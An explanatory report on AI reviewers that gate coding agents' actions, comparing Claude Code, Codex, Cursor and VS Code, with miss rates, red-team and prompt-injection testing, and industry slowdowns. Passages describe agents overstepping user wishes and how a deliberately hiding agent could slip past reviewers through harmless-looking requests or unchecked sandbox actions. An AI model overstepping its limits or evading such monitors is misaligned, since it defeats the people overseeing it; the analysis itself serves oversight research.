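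Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier that decides which of an agent's actions to block. A fast filter answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the model then reasons more carefully about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5%, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

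If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in every 10,000 actions the second stage lets through about one more dangerous action and avoids about 810 needless blocks. That is a good trade for ordinary coding, where a needless block usually leads to one retry, but a bad one if the dangerous action could destroy a company's records. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%.

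### From research preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for Team plan customers. It reached the cheaper Pro plan in the week of 18 May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026), and all users on 10 July. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, leaving large organisations to opt in. In late October, the company began making it the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Newer versions of Claude Code also start in auto mode on every plan for people who use a terminal or the VS Code editor. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval.

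Anthropic's engineers built the feature mainly for people who were skipping permission checks altogether, and it is clearly safer for them. The engineers wrote that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Once it became the default, it applied to these careful users too unless they changed the setting. Anthropic defends the default by arguing that careful users are rare, and its study of paid testers supports this. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

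### What comparable products do

OpenAI released a similar feature, called Auto-review, for its Codex agent in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions within the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The AI reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so only three cases reached a person.

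The sandbox therefore let through nearly 13 times as many actions without a question as the AI reviewer did. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, recommends adjusting the sandbox first if too many routine actions need review. The shop owner's equivalent is an account holding only £5,000, which limits the damage whether or not anyone reviews the payments.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses a small classifier that can read the relevant files before it decides whether to block an action. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a more cautious arrangement in VS Code, where an AI judge is optional and the user decides on any action the judge doesn't approve.

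| Product | What happens after the AI reviewer refuses | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The agent tries another way, and the user is asked after repeated blocks | AI review |
| Codex | The agent finds a safer way or asks, and its turn ends after repeated refusals | Manual approval |
| Cursor | The agent tries another way, and some refusals reach the user | AI review for new users |
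| VS Code with Copilot | The user decides | Manual approval |

AI reviewers are also beginning to approve finished work. Since September 2026, Copilot's approval can count towards the number required to merge a pull request, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen files. A company could let Copilot approve documentation changes while people review changes to the payment system.

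### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

An AI reviewer is least useful when it misreads a situation in the same way as the agent. Suppose that 30% of an agent's wrong payments come from invoices that any copy of its model would misread, and that a reviewer running the same model catches 95% of the others. That reviewer catches 66.5% of all wrong payments. A second copy would raise the total to 69.8%, and adding more copies could never raise it above 70%. A person who independently caught a quarter of the mistakes the first reviewer missed would raise the total to 74.9%. But if she caught only 5% of them, as Anthropic's testers did with the commands its classifier missed, she would add less than the second copy.

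It is hard to tell how often a reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. Claude Code's reviewer is normally Claude Sonnet 5, which comes from the same company as the agents it reviews and probably shares much of their training. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, the model doing the work usually reviews itself. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Shared mistakes could explain the gap, but so could the differences between the two kinds of action. The real cases also leave out any that neither a person nor a later check noticed.

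A company can make an agent and its reviewer less likely to share mistakes by giving them different information. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations and the contents of files and web pages from its classifier, so that neither a persuasive argument nor a misleading document can sway it. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks facts it needs, such as whether a job the agent wants to delete belongs to the user. OpenAI's reviewer gets the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, which gives it more information but exposes it to more of the same influences. Using a model from another company might also help, though models trained on similar text may still share some errors.

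None of this protects well against an agent that deliberately hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could make requests that look harmless, or act within the sandbox, where their reviewer never checks.

Someone also has to check the reviewer. Auditing the actions it allowed is a weak test because so few of them are dangerous. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer misses 17% of those, a random sample of 300 allowed actions would contain a dangerous one only about 5% of the time. Planting dangerous actions for the reviewer to catch reveals much more, as it does with human reviewers. Anthropic paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to write attacks, and used some of them to improve the classifier while Apollo held back others for a second test. The classifier's miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious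 than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the figure doesn't estimate everyday performance.

Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in outside content could make agents do harm. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, the attempts consisted of 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. If repeats tend to turn out the same way, the test amounts to about 72 checks, which rule out only success rates above about 4% on similar scenarios. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of the attempts succeeded against recent Claude models, so most of the protection in this test came from the models themselves.

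Cursor also used a test that took less effort. Gomes and McPeak ran the same cases repeatedly and looked for actions that the classifier sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked, which usually meant that its instructions were unclear. This test misses mistakes that the classifier makes every time.

### Adding people

A second human reviewer greatly shortens the queue, as one did in the accounts department. With two reviewers handling 11 requests an hour, the reviews there were worth about $42 an hour, but that figure subtracts the reviewers' pay only for the time they spend reviewing. Each would be busy less than half the time, so if the company hired both solely to review and paid them $60 for every hour, it would lose about $23 an hour.

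Extra reviewers are therefore worth their cost when they have other work they can easily interrupt, or when the stakes are high. If every payment were for $5,000, the two full-time reviewers would gain the company about $500 an hour. Hiring doesn't help, however, if reviewers approve almost everything, or if a decision depends on something only the owner knows about her own wishes.

### Slowing the AI down

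The remaining option is to have the AI produce less. If agents propose 15 changes an hour and people can review 12, the backlog grows by 24 changes in an eight-hour day, and reviewers start the next day two hours behind. The software developer Armin Ronacher argues in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that a project in this position has to limit what comes in. He points to OpenClaw, an open-source project that had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting. One person spending 15 minutes on each would need about 16 working weeks to clear them, and many would be out of date by then. Another open-source project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests unless they come from trusted contributors.

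Pi's rule saves attention but loses some good contributions from strangers. A company that limits its own agents can choose better, because it can drop the least valuable tasks first. The loss may be small where the extra output wasn't reaching anyone, as with the many new apps that found no audience.

AI laboratories have also slowed their development of new models, though not the work that agents do for customers. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted in August that the summer's pauses had happened without a formal agreement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body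 of data.

Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, which he called very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic used the time partly to move staff to safety and security work. Dozens of engineers had already switched from improving the models' abilities, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic will lose somewhat less than six weeks of progress.

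Amodei also wants US law to slow the whole industry. A longer Chinese version of the same article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, describes a proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve later ones. This would give people time to find a new model's faults before they could carry over to its successors.

### Is the shortage of attention chosen?

People who favour more autonomy can argue that approval prompts already protect very little. Besides the study of paid testers, they can cite Anthropic's finding that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues saw a similar pattern among OpenAI's staff. On this view, the realistic alternative to an automated check is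 a user who has switched off most of the checks.

Approval prompts also delay useful work. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic's collection of customer accounts, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under manual approval. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests.

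That last figure is weak evidence, since people who adopt auto mode may have been more productive anyway. The extra pull requests also need reviewing, so some of the attention saved on single steps goes to the finished product. If reviewing already took up four-fifths of the time a team set aside for it, 25% more work would fill all of that time, and the queue would keep growing.

The evidence against prompts is stronger, but it supports replacing them with a better check, not removing checks. It also concerns a poor kind of human review, in which people make dozens of small decisions with little context. Users are much more willing to reject a plan than a prompt. Some of Vorwerck's interviewees save their attention for certain kinds of work. One, who works on cloud systems at the payroll company Gusto, uses auto mode for most tasks but verifies every action by hand when Claude is working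 on production infrastructure. Another doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

Sceptics can reply that companies create the shortage themselves. The software company whose reviewers fell behind had set out to double its output. Products also affect how often people get a say. Anthropic's documentation says that auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. In *Run mode not respected*, a forum thread started by Paul_Boudreaux, a customer complained about a checkbox that switches on Cursor's automatic reviewer, and the company's staff called it "an intentional nudge". Microsoft keeps manual approval as the default for much the same kind of work, so coding does not require a different default.

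Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence that even a company under intense pressure can slow down and move attention to where it is scarce. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. The company's share price rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News, although an analyst's recommendation and its addition to a share index came on the same day.

The main reply to this argument is that a company that checks carefully may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its September pause in training and testing its strongest models put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If rivals agree to slow down together, the authorities may treat the agreement as illegal collusion, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. An industry may therefore be able to choose its pace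 when no single company can, but it would need common rules, much as an exchange has to halt trading for everyone at once.

The people making these arguments have interests of their own. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from smaller rivals, and a slower race would also save the laboratories money. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the hardware, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

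Competition can explain why a company lets its agents act unchecked, but it doesn't make that acceptable to the people harmed by the mistakes. Suppose an agent earns its company $3 per task, while its mistakes cost customers an average of $4 per task. A review that stopped 60% of the mistakes would reduce the customers' loss to $1.60, but it would cost the company $5, leaving it with a $2 loss. The best outcome is for the agent not to do the task, but the company has no reason to choose that unless it has to pay for the harm. Under Amodei's proposals, companies would remain liable for damage even if they had followed every safety rule.
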